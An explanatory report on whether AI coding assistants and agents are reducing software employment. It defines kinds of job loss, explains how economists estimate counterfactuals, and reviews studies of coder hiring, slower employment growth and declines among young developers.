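# Are AI coding agents already causing job losses in software services?

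## What counts as a job lost to AI in software

AI tools can now write, test and repair software from a request in ordinary English, work that companies pay programmers to do. Economists and employers disagree about whether programmers have already lost jobs to these tools. Much of the disagreement arises because they define a lost job differently.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce. It counted 692,510 from January to November 2026, including 178,450 at technology companies, more than in any other industry (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 cuts across all industries, or 21 percent, according to a summary of the same count by the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

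The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, which projects 10 percent more by 2035. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* found little evidence that AI is causing significant job losses in the economy as a whole. Technology companies can cut jobs while the number of developers grows, because the cuts also fall on recruiters and salespeople. An occupation can also grow while thousands of people fail to get into it.

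### The tools and the companies

A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes it. GitHub Copilot, the best known of the early ones, offers the next line or block, and the programmer accepts, changes or rejects it. A coding agent takes on a whole task. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read all of a project's code, add a feature, run the result and submit the change for review, as *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes. Some agents are closer to assistants than others, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* separates those that work interactively with a programmer from those that work autonomously.

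An assistant still needs a person to work with it, so it can reduce the need for staff only by making each person faster, whereas an agent can take over a complete assignment that a team might have given its newest member. Some of the most careful evidence so far concerns assistants. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 large companies that used GitHub's code-management platform, but the tool it examined was Copilot, and its data end in June 2025.

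Software publishers employ only 10 percent of developers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, while banks, insurers and manufacturers employ many others. The largest group, 29 percent, works in computer systems design and related services. This category roughly matches what the trade calls IT services, in which companies build, test and maintain software for other organisations under contract. Cognizant is one of the largest of these companies, and its annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists consulting, application development, systems integration, quality assurance and application maintenance among its services. A bank might hire such a company to build a payments app, connect it to the bank's older systems and keep it running for years. India is the industry's leading exporter. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's think tank,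 puts the sector's annual revenue there at about $265 billion, nearly 7 percent of GDP.

IT services companies have a particular reason to worry about faster coding. Under their traditional contract, which the trade calls time-and-material billing, the client pays for the hours and the people that a job takes, as Outlook Business' *AI Pushes IT Services to Outcome-Based Deals as Clients Demand Results* explains. So, roughly,

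revenue = engineers × billable hours per engineer × hourly rate.

Suppose 100 engineers each bill 1,800 hours a year at $30 an hour, bringing their company $5.4 million. If a coding agent cuts the hours by a quarter and the rate stays the same, the same work brings in $4.05 million and occupies 75 engineers. The company must then find new work for the other 25 or employ fewer people. A company that bills by the hour earns less from a project when it works faster. Revenue and headcount in Indian IT have historically grown together, and AI is weakening the link, according to Outlook Business' *From Wall Street to Dalal Street, the Billable-Hour Era Is Being Questioned*.

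Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor keeps the saving, at least until the client asks for a share of it. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the Indian company Persistent Systems, told Reuters, in a report published by Deccan Chronicle as *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. The industry no longer bills only by staff hours. Executives said in Cognizant's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that fixed-price and per-transaction work had passed half of the company's revenue, and that revenue per employee had risen 5 percent over the year.

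### Five meanings of job loss

In the narrowest sense, a job is lost to AI when an employer dismisses a developer because AI now does the work. Outsiders can see the dismissal, but the reason is harder to verify because usually only the employer's word supports it, and employers have motives for preferring one explanation to another. The SIEPR researchers think that some companies citing AI are really undoing their over-hiring during the pandemic. Critics call this AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. The researchers think other companies want to free up cash for AI investments. If a company dismisses programmers to pay for AI, AI has in a sense caused the job losses, but they are not displacement, which means the loss of work because a machine now does it.

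Forgone hiring occurs when an employer does not offer a job that it would have offered without AI. Current employees keep their jobs, but the number of jobs lost can still be large because so much hiring only replaces people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers, a group of 1.9 million, but expects the group to grow by only about 18,500 a year. The other 88,000 or so openings must come from people changing occupation or leaving the workforce. If employers stopped filling those openings and created no new jobs, the group would shrink by over 4 percent a year without any dismissals. Any figure for forgone hiring is an estimate, because observers can count advertisements and hires but not the jobs that employers never advertised.

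Sometimes the claim is that total employment has grown more slowly than it would have without AI, even if it is still rising. If the number of developers grew by 3 percent but would have grown by 5 percent, the shortfall is 2 percent of the starting workforce, though only the 3 percent growth is visible. Slower employment growth overlaps with forgone hiring but differs from it, because the change in headcount equals hires minus departures. If a firm hires ten fewer people and six fewer developers quit because the job market is weak, headcount ends up only four lower. Raymond and Dillon estimated that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to about 39, at companies that adopted it because a routine contract review made adoption easier. They found no meaningful change in departures and no change in technical headcount over the first year. Headcount alone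 would therefore have shown no lost jobs, even though the drop in hiring would have considerably reduced new graduates' prospects.

An anticipatory cut is a reduction in staff or hiring that a company makes because it expects AI to do the work in the future. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a survey of executives about this practice. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 respondents said they had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. The survey covered companies in general and its figures are for executives, not jobs, so it doesn't show how many software jobs were cut. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, was sceptical in Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?*, saying that companies expect AI to take over the jobs, "But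 it hasn't happened yet." Anticipatory cuts are still job losses, but they aren't evidence that AI can do the work, and an employer who guessed wrong may have to hire again. Outsiders can see the cuts but need managers' accounts or internal records to learn what the managers expected.

Finally, people talk about predicted losses as though they had already happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could push unemployment to 20 percent. Company executives expect a far smaller effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Davis, Foster and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years, while on average firms forecast a 0.7 percent cut in employment over the next three. Predicted losses cannot yet be observed or estimated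 because they have not happened. If managers cut jobs now because of a forecast, those losses belong with the anticipatory cuts.

### A firm that stops replacing people

A hypothetical firm has 100 developers. Ten resign each year, and the firm has always replaced them. In January it buys a coding agent and stops hiring, and by December it has 90 developers. It would not appear on any list of announced layoffs, because it has dismissed nobody.

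So the firm has 10 fewer jobs, but it dismissed no one. Whether AI caused the loss depends on what the firm would have done without the agent, and several answers are possible.

| What the firm would have done without AI | Developers in December without AI | Effect of AI, given 90 in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced all ten and hired five more for a new product | 105 | 15 fewer |
| Replaced all ten | 100 | 10 fewer |
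| Replaced four, because high interest rates had squeezed its budget | 94 | 4 fewer |
| Replaced nobody, because it had hired too many people earlier | 90 | None |
| Replaced nobody and dismissed five, after losing a client that the agent's savings helped it keep | 85 | 5 more |

The firm looks the same from outside in every row. Even its own managers may not know for certain which row they are in.

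To blame AI, an observer would first need to know whether the departed developers' work still gets done. If the firm's output has fallen in proportion to its staff, the firm may simply have become smaller. If output has held up, the agent may be doing the work, but the remaining developers may also be working longer hours, or the firm may have sent the work to a contractor abroad. Records of which tasks the agent completed, and how much correction they needed, would help determine how much of the work it took over.

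The classification also depends on when and why the managers made the decision. If they froze hiring after a six-month trial in which the agent reliably handled the routine repairs that new recruits used to do, the ten unfilled jobs count as hiring forgone because AI does the work. If they froze it the week after a sales presentation, the same ten jobs are an anticipatory cut, and the firm may have to start recruiting again in the spring to clear a backlog of unfinished work. If the finance director plans to continue the freeze until 70 developers remain, the next 20 jobs are a prediction and should not be added to the ten.

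A job lost at one firm may also not be lost to the occupation. The ten who resigned may be writing software somewhere else, and so may the ten whom the firm would have hired. Raymond and Dillon caution that their own results could overstate the loss in this way, because candidates whom large adopting companies turn away may find work at smaller employers or in other technical jobs. They add that the results could also understate it, since a company that adopts AI and expands may take business, and therefore jobs, from its competitors.

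### How researchers estimate what they cannot see

The middle column of the table shows an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, which economists call a counterfactual. Researchers can't observe the same year without the agent, so they look for a stand-in.

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another that AI did not affect, or had not affected yet. Give the invented firm a neighbour in the same business that also had 100 developers in January, bought no agent and ended the year with 96. The neighbour lived through the same interest rates and the same market. Its loss of 4 therefore stands in for what would have happened anyway, and the calculation is

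(90 − 100) − (96 − 100) = −6.

On this estimate, AI accounts for six of the ten missing jobs. The estimate holds only if employment at the two firms would have moved in parallel had neither bought an agent. Nobody can check that for the year in question, but researchers can check whether employment at the two firms moved in parallel in earlier years.

Suppose the first firm had already shrunk from 106 to 100 jobs in the previous year, while its neighbour stayed level. It was then losing six jobs a year relative to its neighbour before the agent arrived, the same number as the supposed effect. Economists call this earlier divergence a pre-trend, and here it would mean that no one could confidently attribute any of the later job losses to AI.

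Companies that eventually bought Copilot had hired unusually heavily in 2021 and then slowed down sharply in 2022, before Copilot went on sale to large organisations in January 2023. When Raymond and Dillon compared them with companies that never bought it, before and after late 2022, the buyers' technical hiring appeared to fall by 10.1 percent and their technical headcount appeared to rise by 6.7 percent. The same comparison could be used to claim that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, and neither claim would be sound. Raymond and Dillon therefore based their main estimates on the dates of contract reviews that companies had scheduled before Copilot existed, because those dates have little to do with how fast a company was planning to hire. They compared companies whose review date had arrived with companies still waiting for theirs.

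Researchers who cannot see who uses AI often use exposure instead, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used to do. The SIEPR researchers sorted American workers into five equal groups by such a score. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This simple difference-in-differences comparison shows no sign of harm. But the government survey behind the rates assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not assigned to any occupation. The comparison can therefore miss forgone hiring at the entry level, where researchers have found a gap between young software workers and their older colleagues. A high score also does not necessarily mean that workers will be displaced, because a developer whose work is highly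 exposed may become more productive and more sought after.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) scores listed US companies' exposure to AI agents by how closely their share prices moved with weekly growth in the use of agents. The paper assumes that, without the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, job advertisements would have grown at similar rates at companies with high and low scores, after allowing for industry and company characteristics. It found no statistically significant difference in their trends before the release. In the six months after the release, growth in advertisements was 4.73 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure, a measure of the typical spread between companies. This is an indirect estimate of forgone hiring, because an advertisement is not yet a hire and a share price reflects investors' beliefs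 about a company as well as the work its staff do.

Any such estimate comes from a limited sample, and a confidence interval shows how much the estimate might vary from one sample to another. Suppose a researcher studies several hundred pairs of firms like the two neighbours and finds an average effect of six lost jobs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from three to nine. If other researchers repeated the study many times on fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect. Raymond and Dillon calculated their interval for the effect of adopting Copilot by drawing 1,000 random samples of companies from their data, estimating the effect in each and taking the range that held the middle 95 percent of the estimates.

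If the confidence interval ran instead from thirteen jobs lost to one job gained, it would include zero, and the researcher would report no statistically significant effect. Newspapers tend to report that as "no effect", although the data would still be compatible with a loss of twelve jobs per firm. A narrow interval can also mislead. It accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a badly chosen comparison group, so a study with millions of records can produce a precise but wrong estimate if employment in the two groups was already diverging sharply before AI agents arrived.

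## Slower growth in programming employment

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) examined whether the number of people who program computers for a living in the United States changed course once AI could write code. The number was still rising, but by about 1 percent a year, down from almost 5 percent. After adjusting for how the industries that employ coders fared, they estimate that something specific to coders has lowered their annual employment growth by about 3 percentage points. Crane and Soto are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which circulates such papers to invite criticism and does not necessarily share their conclusions.

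### Who counts as a coder

Job titles in software are imprecise, so Crane and Soto chose occupations by skill. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, rates how important computer programming is to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto classed anyone in an occupation scoring above 2.76 as a coder. This group made up 3.7 percent of US employment in 2022, or about 5.7 million people. It includes software developers, computer programmers, web developers, and database and network administrators, but also physicists and some mathematicians. The threshold is just above the 2.75 score of computer systems managers, whom Crane and Soto wanted to leave out.

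O*NET has no programming score for software developers, the largest occupation in the group. A statistical model based on the official list of developers' tasks estimated the score at only 2.28, since the list emphasizes planning and meeting clients. Crane and Soto replaced that estimate with a 4 because many developers had described their own work to the Census Bureau in terms like "write code". Developers and programmers together make up only about 45 percent of the coders in the study, which affects how far its results apply to software jobs.

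The head count comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government also uses to calculate the unemployment rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Since the pandemic, total employment has grown more slowly in this survey than in the government's larger survey of employers. In the year to March 2024, it grew 0.3 percent in the household survey and 1.2 percent in the employer survey. Crane and Soto therefore multiplied coders' share of employment in the household survey by total employment in the employer survey. Without this correction, employment growth in many occupations would have appeared to slow after the pandemic when it had not.

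### Growth before and after ChatGPT

The study fits two straight lines to the logarithm of coder employment, one for the months before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one for the months since:

ln(coders) = α + β₁ × after + β₂ × time + β₃ × after × time + error

The variable "after" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant percentage growth rate, so β₂ is the growth rate before the break and β₃ is the change in that rate at the break. β₁ lets the level of employment jump at the break. Some AI coding tools were available before November 2022, but Crane and Soto think most managers first learned what the technology might do when ChatGPT appeared.

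Coder employment grew by 4.9 percent a year before the break in November 2022, compared with about 1.3 percent for private employment as a whole. Its growth then slowed by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1 percent a year. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.2 to 4.6 points for the slowdown. Excluding the worst of the pandemic, from January 2020 to June 2021, makes almost no difference. Excluding 2022 and 2023, in case AI's effect did not begin exactly at the break, reduces the slowdown to 3.3 points.

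Growth slowed most in "coder-intensive" industries, the paper's term for those where coders are at least a tenth of the workforce. It fell from 6.1 percent a year to roughly zero in those industries, and from 3.9 to 1.9 percent in all others.

These figures cannot show that AI caused the slowdown. Interest rates rose in 2022 and the pandemic boom in online services ended. Either could have slowed hiring across the software industry, including for jobs that don't involve programming.

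### Separating coders from their industries

If a software company shrinks because its customers have less money, it should need fewer accountants and salespeople as well as fewer coders. It should need fewer coders in particular if AI has started to do the coding. Crane and Soto use this difference to build their counterfactual.

Let sᵢ be the share of all coders who worked in industry i in the previous month, cᵢ the growth of coder jobs in that industry, and gᵢ the growth of all its jobs. The growth of coder employment in the whole economy is then a weighted average, Σ sᵢcᵢ. Adding and subtracting gᵢ splits it in two:

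Σ sᵢcᵢ = Σ sᵢgᵢ + Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ)

The between-industry part, Σ sᵢgᵢ, is how fast coder employment would have grown if coders' share of each industry's jobs had stayed constant. The within-industry part, Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ), is negative when coder jobs grow more slowly than other jobs in the same industries.

Suppose 60 percent of coders work in an industry that grows by 2 percent while its coder jobs stay flat. The other 40 percent work in an industry that grows by 1 percent while its coder jobs fall by 1 percent.

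- Between-industry part: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.6%
- Actual growth of coder jobs: 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × (−1%) = −0.4%
- Within-industry part: −0.4% − 1.6% = −2.0%

For every 100,000 coders at the start, there are now 99,600, a drop of 400. If the number of coders had grown as fast as employment in their industries, there would now be 101,600, so the shortfall is 2,000.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the changes. It is informative about AI only under the assumption that, without a shock specific to coders, their share of each industry's jobs would have stayed the same as the industry grew or shrank. The within-industry part would then be zero without such a shock, and any departure from zero would measure the shock.

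Crane and Soto also leave coders out when they measure how fast each industry grew, because coders are such a large part of some industries. In computer systems design, which roughly corresponds to IT services, they hold 45 percent of the jobs. If coder jobs there fell by 10 percent and nothing else changed, the industry would shrink by 4.5 percent. Counting coders would then make almost half of their losses look like the result of a weak industry.

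With this control, coder employment growth after November 2022 still fell by 3.2 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.0 to 4.5.

| Industries | Coder growth before, % a year | Coder growth after, % a year | Change, points | Change with industry control, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9 | 1.0 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Coder-intensive | 6.1 | −0.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other | 3.9 | 1.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

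In coder-intensive industries, the control accounts for over 40 percent of the slowdown. In other industries, it makes the slowdown larger, because the rest of the workforce there was growing faster than before. As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same regression on the fifth of workers whose jobs AI affects least. Employment growth in that group changed by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points, but it slowed by a moderate 1 point when they left out 2022 and 2023.

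They also tested the method on older cases where economists broadly agree about what happened. Employment of sewing machine operators fell mostly because the American textile industry shrank, and the control series falls too. The number of bank tellers stayed roughly flat after 1980 while banking grew, so the method shows a large negative shock specific to tellers, as expected from the spread of cash machines.

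The method also leaves out jobs that a technology creates by expanding an industry, as happened with bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more of them and hire tellers to staff them. The decomposition attributes that growth to the industry and counts only the substitution as an effect of the machines. AI could likewise replace some coding work but also make software cheaper, which may raise demand enough to employ more coders. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that this has happened. The method can also miss job losses caused by AI. If clients use AI to do work that they used to send to contractors, a contracting firm may shrink as a whole, salespeople included, and the control would attribute that loss to the industry rather than to AI.

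### How firm the estimate is

The method cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected coders but not their colleagues. One possibility is a change in US tax law that, from 2022, made companies deduct research and development costs over several years instead of all at once. These costs usually include developers' salaries. Studies disagree about whether the change reduced research spending. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown outside the coder-intensive industries, where the tax change should have mattered less. They take this as some evidence against the tax explanation, but say the question needs more research.

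Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already losing about 1 point a year relative to the control, and 2.4 points a year in coder-intensive industries. The regression allows for this pre-trend because it measures the change in the growth rate. But the trend suggests that coders' share of jobs was not stable even before the supposed shock.

The control series probably grows too fast. Coder growth fell from 4.9 percent a year before November 2022 to 1.0 percent afterwards, while growth relative to the control fell from −1.0 to −4.2 points. The control must therefore have grown by 5.8 percent a year in the first period and 5.2 percent in the second. Payroll data in the same paper show much slower growth. Employment in coder-intensive industries grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, and total private employment grew by an average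 of less than 2 percent a year in both periods. The cause may be noise, because the household survey reaches few people in some industries and random swings can push an index upward when it links one month's growth to the next. A constant upward drift would cancel out of the estimated slowdown, but it would exaggerate how far coders had fallen behind by any given date.

Crane and Soto also report a version in which the control covers each industry's whole workforce, including coders. The control grows by a more believable 3.1 percent a year before the break and 1.5 percent after, and the estimated slowdown is 2.2 points. This version probably understates the slowdown, because weak coder employment also lowers the control's growth. A slowdown of 2 to 3 points therefore seems a fairer estimate than 3 alone.

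The results in the paper's appendix raise more doubt about whether the slowdown applies to software jobs specifically. When Crane and Soto cut the group of coders to about half its size, keeping the occupations with the highest programming scores, the slowdown shrank to 1.2 points and was only weakly significant. By their ranking, a group of that size consists almost entirely of software developers, programmers, and network and database administrators. When they also left out 2022 and 2023, growth appeared to have risen by 1.7 points. When they instead removed software developers from the full group, the slowdown grew to 4.2 points. These results suggest that developers fared better than the other coders did. Crane and Soto say that they chose a group large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect, and that they would not necessarily expect the results to hold under a different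 definition. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the 3-point estimate describes a broad set of computing and scientific occupations and may well overstate the slowdown among software developers.

The timing fits an AI explanation only loosely. The gap between coders and the control group widened noticeably in mid-2024, which would make sense if managers waited for the tools to improve. But a formal test found breaks in the series in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, and none after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test can't properly separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI, and say their samples are too noisy to settle the question. The data also stop at about the start of 2026, so most of the period after the break was a time of coding assistants rather than coding agents.

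Even if AI is the cause, employment figures cannot show whether firms cut jobs because AI was already doing the work or because they expected it to. Wage data do not help much either. Average pay for coders shows no break in 2022, but hiring fewer beginners would by itself raise the average, which could hide a fall in what a given coder earns.

### The 500,000 missing jobs

The most quoted number from the study is half a million missing jobs. Crane and Soto start from about 5.8 million coders in November 2022 and apply a 3 percent annual shortfall for three years:

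5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.3 million

On this estimate, about 500,000 more coder jobs would have existed without widespread use of AI. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the uncertainty is large. The ends of the confidence interval would give about 340,000 and 740,000 jobs, and a slowdown of 2.2 points would give about 370,000.

Crane and Soto say they do not interpret the number as jobs that AI has eliminated from the economy. Many of the people who would have become coders will have found other work, some of it good. A few may be programming under another title, since AI could be moving coding tasks into management and other occupations. The calculation also ignores any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere, and it does not count dismissals. At 1 percent growth a year, the number of coders would have risen by about 170,000 over the same three years.

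The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* repeats most of these cautions but gets the growth rates wrong. Growth fell by about four fifths, from 4.9 percent to 1 percent, rather than nearly halving. The article also says programmer employment is "still falling by about three percentage points a year" after the industry adjustment, but the paper finds that employment is still growing, at a rate about 3 percentage points lower than before.

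Some people who doubt that AI is causing mass displacement accept that growth has slowed. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* treats the Federal Reserve study as important evidence and argues that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because a firm can shrink through normal turnover within a few years without paying severance or losing the people who know its systems. In *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026), Daniel Lemire, a software performance researcher, points out that developers were a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. That is good evidence against a collapse, but it has little bearing on whether growth has slowed.

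### Which official figures count software workers

*US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* (Kumar, 2026), published in October 2026 by the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, used the US government's "information" sector to measure American IT employment. That sector covers industries that produce and distribute information, including film studios and telephone companies. It excludes computer systems design, which includes contract software firms, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics classes that industry under professional and business services. The article reported that IT employment had fallen to 2.74 million, its lowest level since 2015, and linked the fall to AI, post-pandemic restructuring and layoffs. The Bureau does put the information sector at 2.735 million jobs in September and 2.734 million in October.

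| Industry | October 2025, thousands of jobs | October 2026, thousands of jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 594.1 | 559.1 | −35.0 |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 |
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −23.5 |
| Film and sound recording | 348.0 | 328.4 | −19.6 |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342.8 | 327.6 | −15.2 |
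| Web search, libraries and archives | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 |
| **Information sector, total** | 2,853 | 2,734 | −119 |
| Computer systems design (not in the information sector) | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 |

Computer systems design is a much better guide to IT services than the whole information sector, where telecommunications, film and broadcasting account for almost 60 percent of the losses over the year. Computer systems design lost 1.1 percent of its jobs, a real but small decline, against 4.2 percent for the information sector. The latest monthly figures are provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a loss of 23,000 information jobs for August in *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026), and later revised it to 21,000.

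Employment figures for the software industry include workers who don't program and exclude developers who work for banks and hospitals. Crane and Soto found that more than half of coders work outside the coder-intensive industries. Computer systems design is still by far the largest employer of coders. It employs about a third of them according to the paper's table of industries, but 40 percent according to its introduction.

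Counting by occupation avoids this problem but raises another, because the government lists "computer programmers" and "software developers" separately. Programmers mainly write, change and test code, while developers also work out what a program should do and how to design it. In practice the two jobs overlap. For example, the Census Bureau classed one person as a software developer who had described the job as just "computer programmer".

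There were 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics count republished on the website officeblues (*Software Developers*). The count comes from a survey of employers covering about 830 occupations, which the Bureau describes in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Data USA's *Computer programmers* gives a much smaller number for programmers, 297,506 in 2024, down from 427,639 in 2018. The website labels this 30.4 percent drop "average annual growth", but it is the total over six years, or about 6 percent a year.

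A headline about vanishing programmers can be accurate but misleading, because programming is a small occupation that was shrinking before ChatGPT existed, and the much larger occupation of software developer involves similar work. Some of the decline may reflect employers calling the same people developers. The counts for the two occupations can't safely be added together, since they probably come from different surveys. In the household survey that Crane and Soto use, developers were 1.37 percent of all workers in 2022, which would be around 2.2 million people, far more than employers report. That survey includes the self-employed and relies on how people describe their own work.

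### Why the whole economy shows no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has repeatedly looked for effects of AI across all occupations at once and found none. Its 14 October 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

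Some of the researchers published the test's first edition in 2025 in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. They compared how quickly workers were shifting between occupations after ChatGPT's release with the pace of change after computers and the internet arrived. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster after ChatGPT, but the acceleration had begun before its release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations.

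These results are compatible with a marked slowdown in employment growth among coders, because coders are too few to move the totals much. Suppose that highly exposed occupations make up 20 percent of all jobs, including coders at 3.7 percent. If coder employment after three years is 9 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and nothing else has changed, the exposed group's share falls from 20 percent to about 19.7 percent. A little growth elsewhere in the group would hide the loss completely.

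The shortfall would be no easier to see in unemployment figures. Half a million people are about 0.3 percent of the US labour force, so the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.3 points even if all of them were out of work, and most will have found something else to do. The shortfall also built up over three years, at an average of about 14,000 jobs a month. By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that a monthly change in total employment in the household survey must be about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

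The Yale test still helps rule out larger claims. If AI were displacing office workers on the scale that some executives predict, the exposed occupations should be visibly shrinking, and they are not. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove", and they consider their findings consistent with evidence that AI is contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers.

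## Fewer jobs for young software workers

The best-known evidence that AI has caused job losses concerns workers in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The three Stanford economists present their findings as an early warning and say that they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

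### Where the 19 percent comes from

ADP runs payrolls for American employers with more than 26 million workers in total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the employers that appeared in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. These records include enough people to track a group as small as 23-year-old programmers, while a household survey does not.

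The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. The most exposed fifth includes software developers and computer programmers, as well as customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and chief executives. Lawyers and graphic designers are in the next fifth, and cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed fifth.

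Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent

For every 1,000 exposed jobs that young people held at the start, they held 890 by June 2026. They would have held 1,100 if exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19 percent of 1,100. Only 110 of those are an actual decline. Counting the other 100 assumes that offices would have added young staff as quickly as warehouses, kitchens and care agencies did.

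By the three economists' current measure, the gap has widened by 4 points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent now. Their headline figure has risen by 6 points, from 13 percent in the first version of the paper, in August 2025, to 16 percent in the November version, which used data to September (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*), and now to 19 percent. But the first two figures came from a calculation that compared more and less exposed young workers at the same employer, so that an employer's general troubles would cancel out. The current figure is not adjusted in this way.

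The within-employer estimate has weakened. The economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own histories. Under the sample rules of August 2025, the new data show an estimated decline of about 5 percent for the most exposed fifth, which is less than half the earlier estimate and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent. With looser rules that admit more small employers, the two estimates are about 7 and 11 percent, and both are significant. A figure nearer 10 percent than 19 is therefore a better estimate of the decline after allowing for trouble at particular employers.

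### Young software developers

The paper's online appendix charts the employment of software developers in six age bands, with employment in each band set to 1 in November 2022. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the series monthly, reported large declines among 22- to 25-year-olds, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in all older groups. Customer service representatives show a similar pattern. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, while employment of home health aides has grown fastest in the youngest group.

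This helps to explain how the total number of coders could keep rising, as Crane and Soto found, while many graduates could not find a first job. However, the number of older developers grew partly because existing developers aged. A developer who was 33 in 2022 has since moved into an older age band without anyone hiring or promoting them.

Pay data give little support to the idea that employers value young developers less. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may have cut back mainly on lower-paid recruits, which would raise average pay among those who remained. Fewer young people may also have been looking for these jobs. The payroll data cover only base salary, and software employers could make much of any adjustment through bonuses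 and company shares.

Coding tools cannot be the whole cause of the gap across all occupations. When the economists left out computer occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 19.0 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 19.3 points with those occupations included. Leaving out technology companies reduced the gap to 16.6 points. AI could still be responsible, since it is also used to answer customers and process invoices. But the 19 percent figure mostly reflects workers who do not write software, so it does not estimate the share of junior programming jobs that AI has eliminated.

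Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same test to argue against two rival explanations, the aftermath of the technology industry's pandemic hiring and the 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive. The argument works for receptionists and accountants but not for developers, because the test removes developers from the data. Either cause could still explain much of the decline in jobs for young programmers, even if something else explains the wider pattern.

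### Fewer hires, no extra departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the decline came from fewer hires or more departures. They counted a hire when a worker appeared on a payroll but had not been on it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a payroll. They then divided each twelve-month total by the group's headcount at the start of the period.

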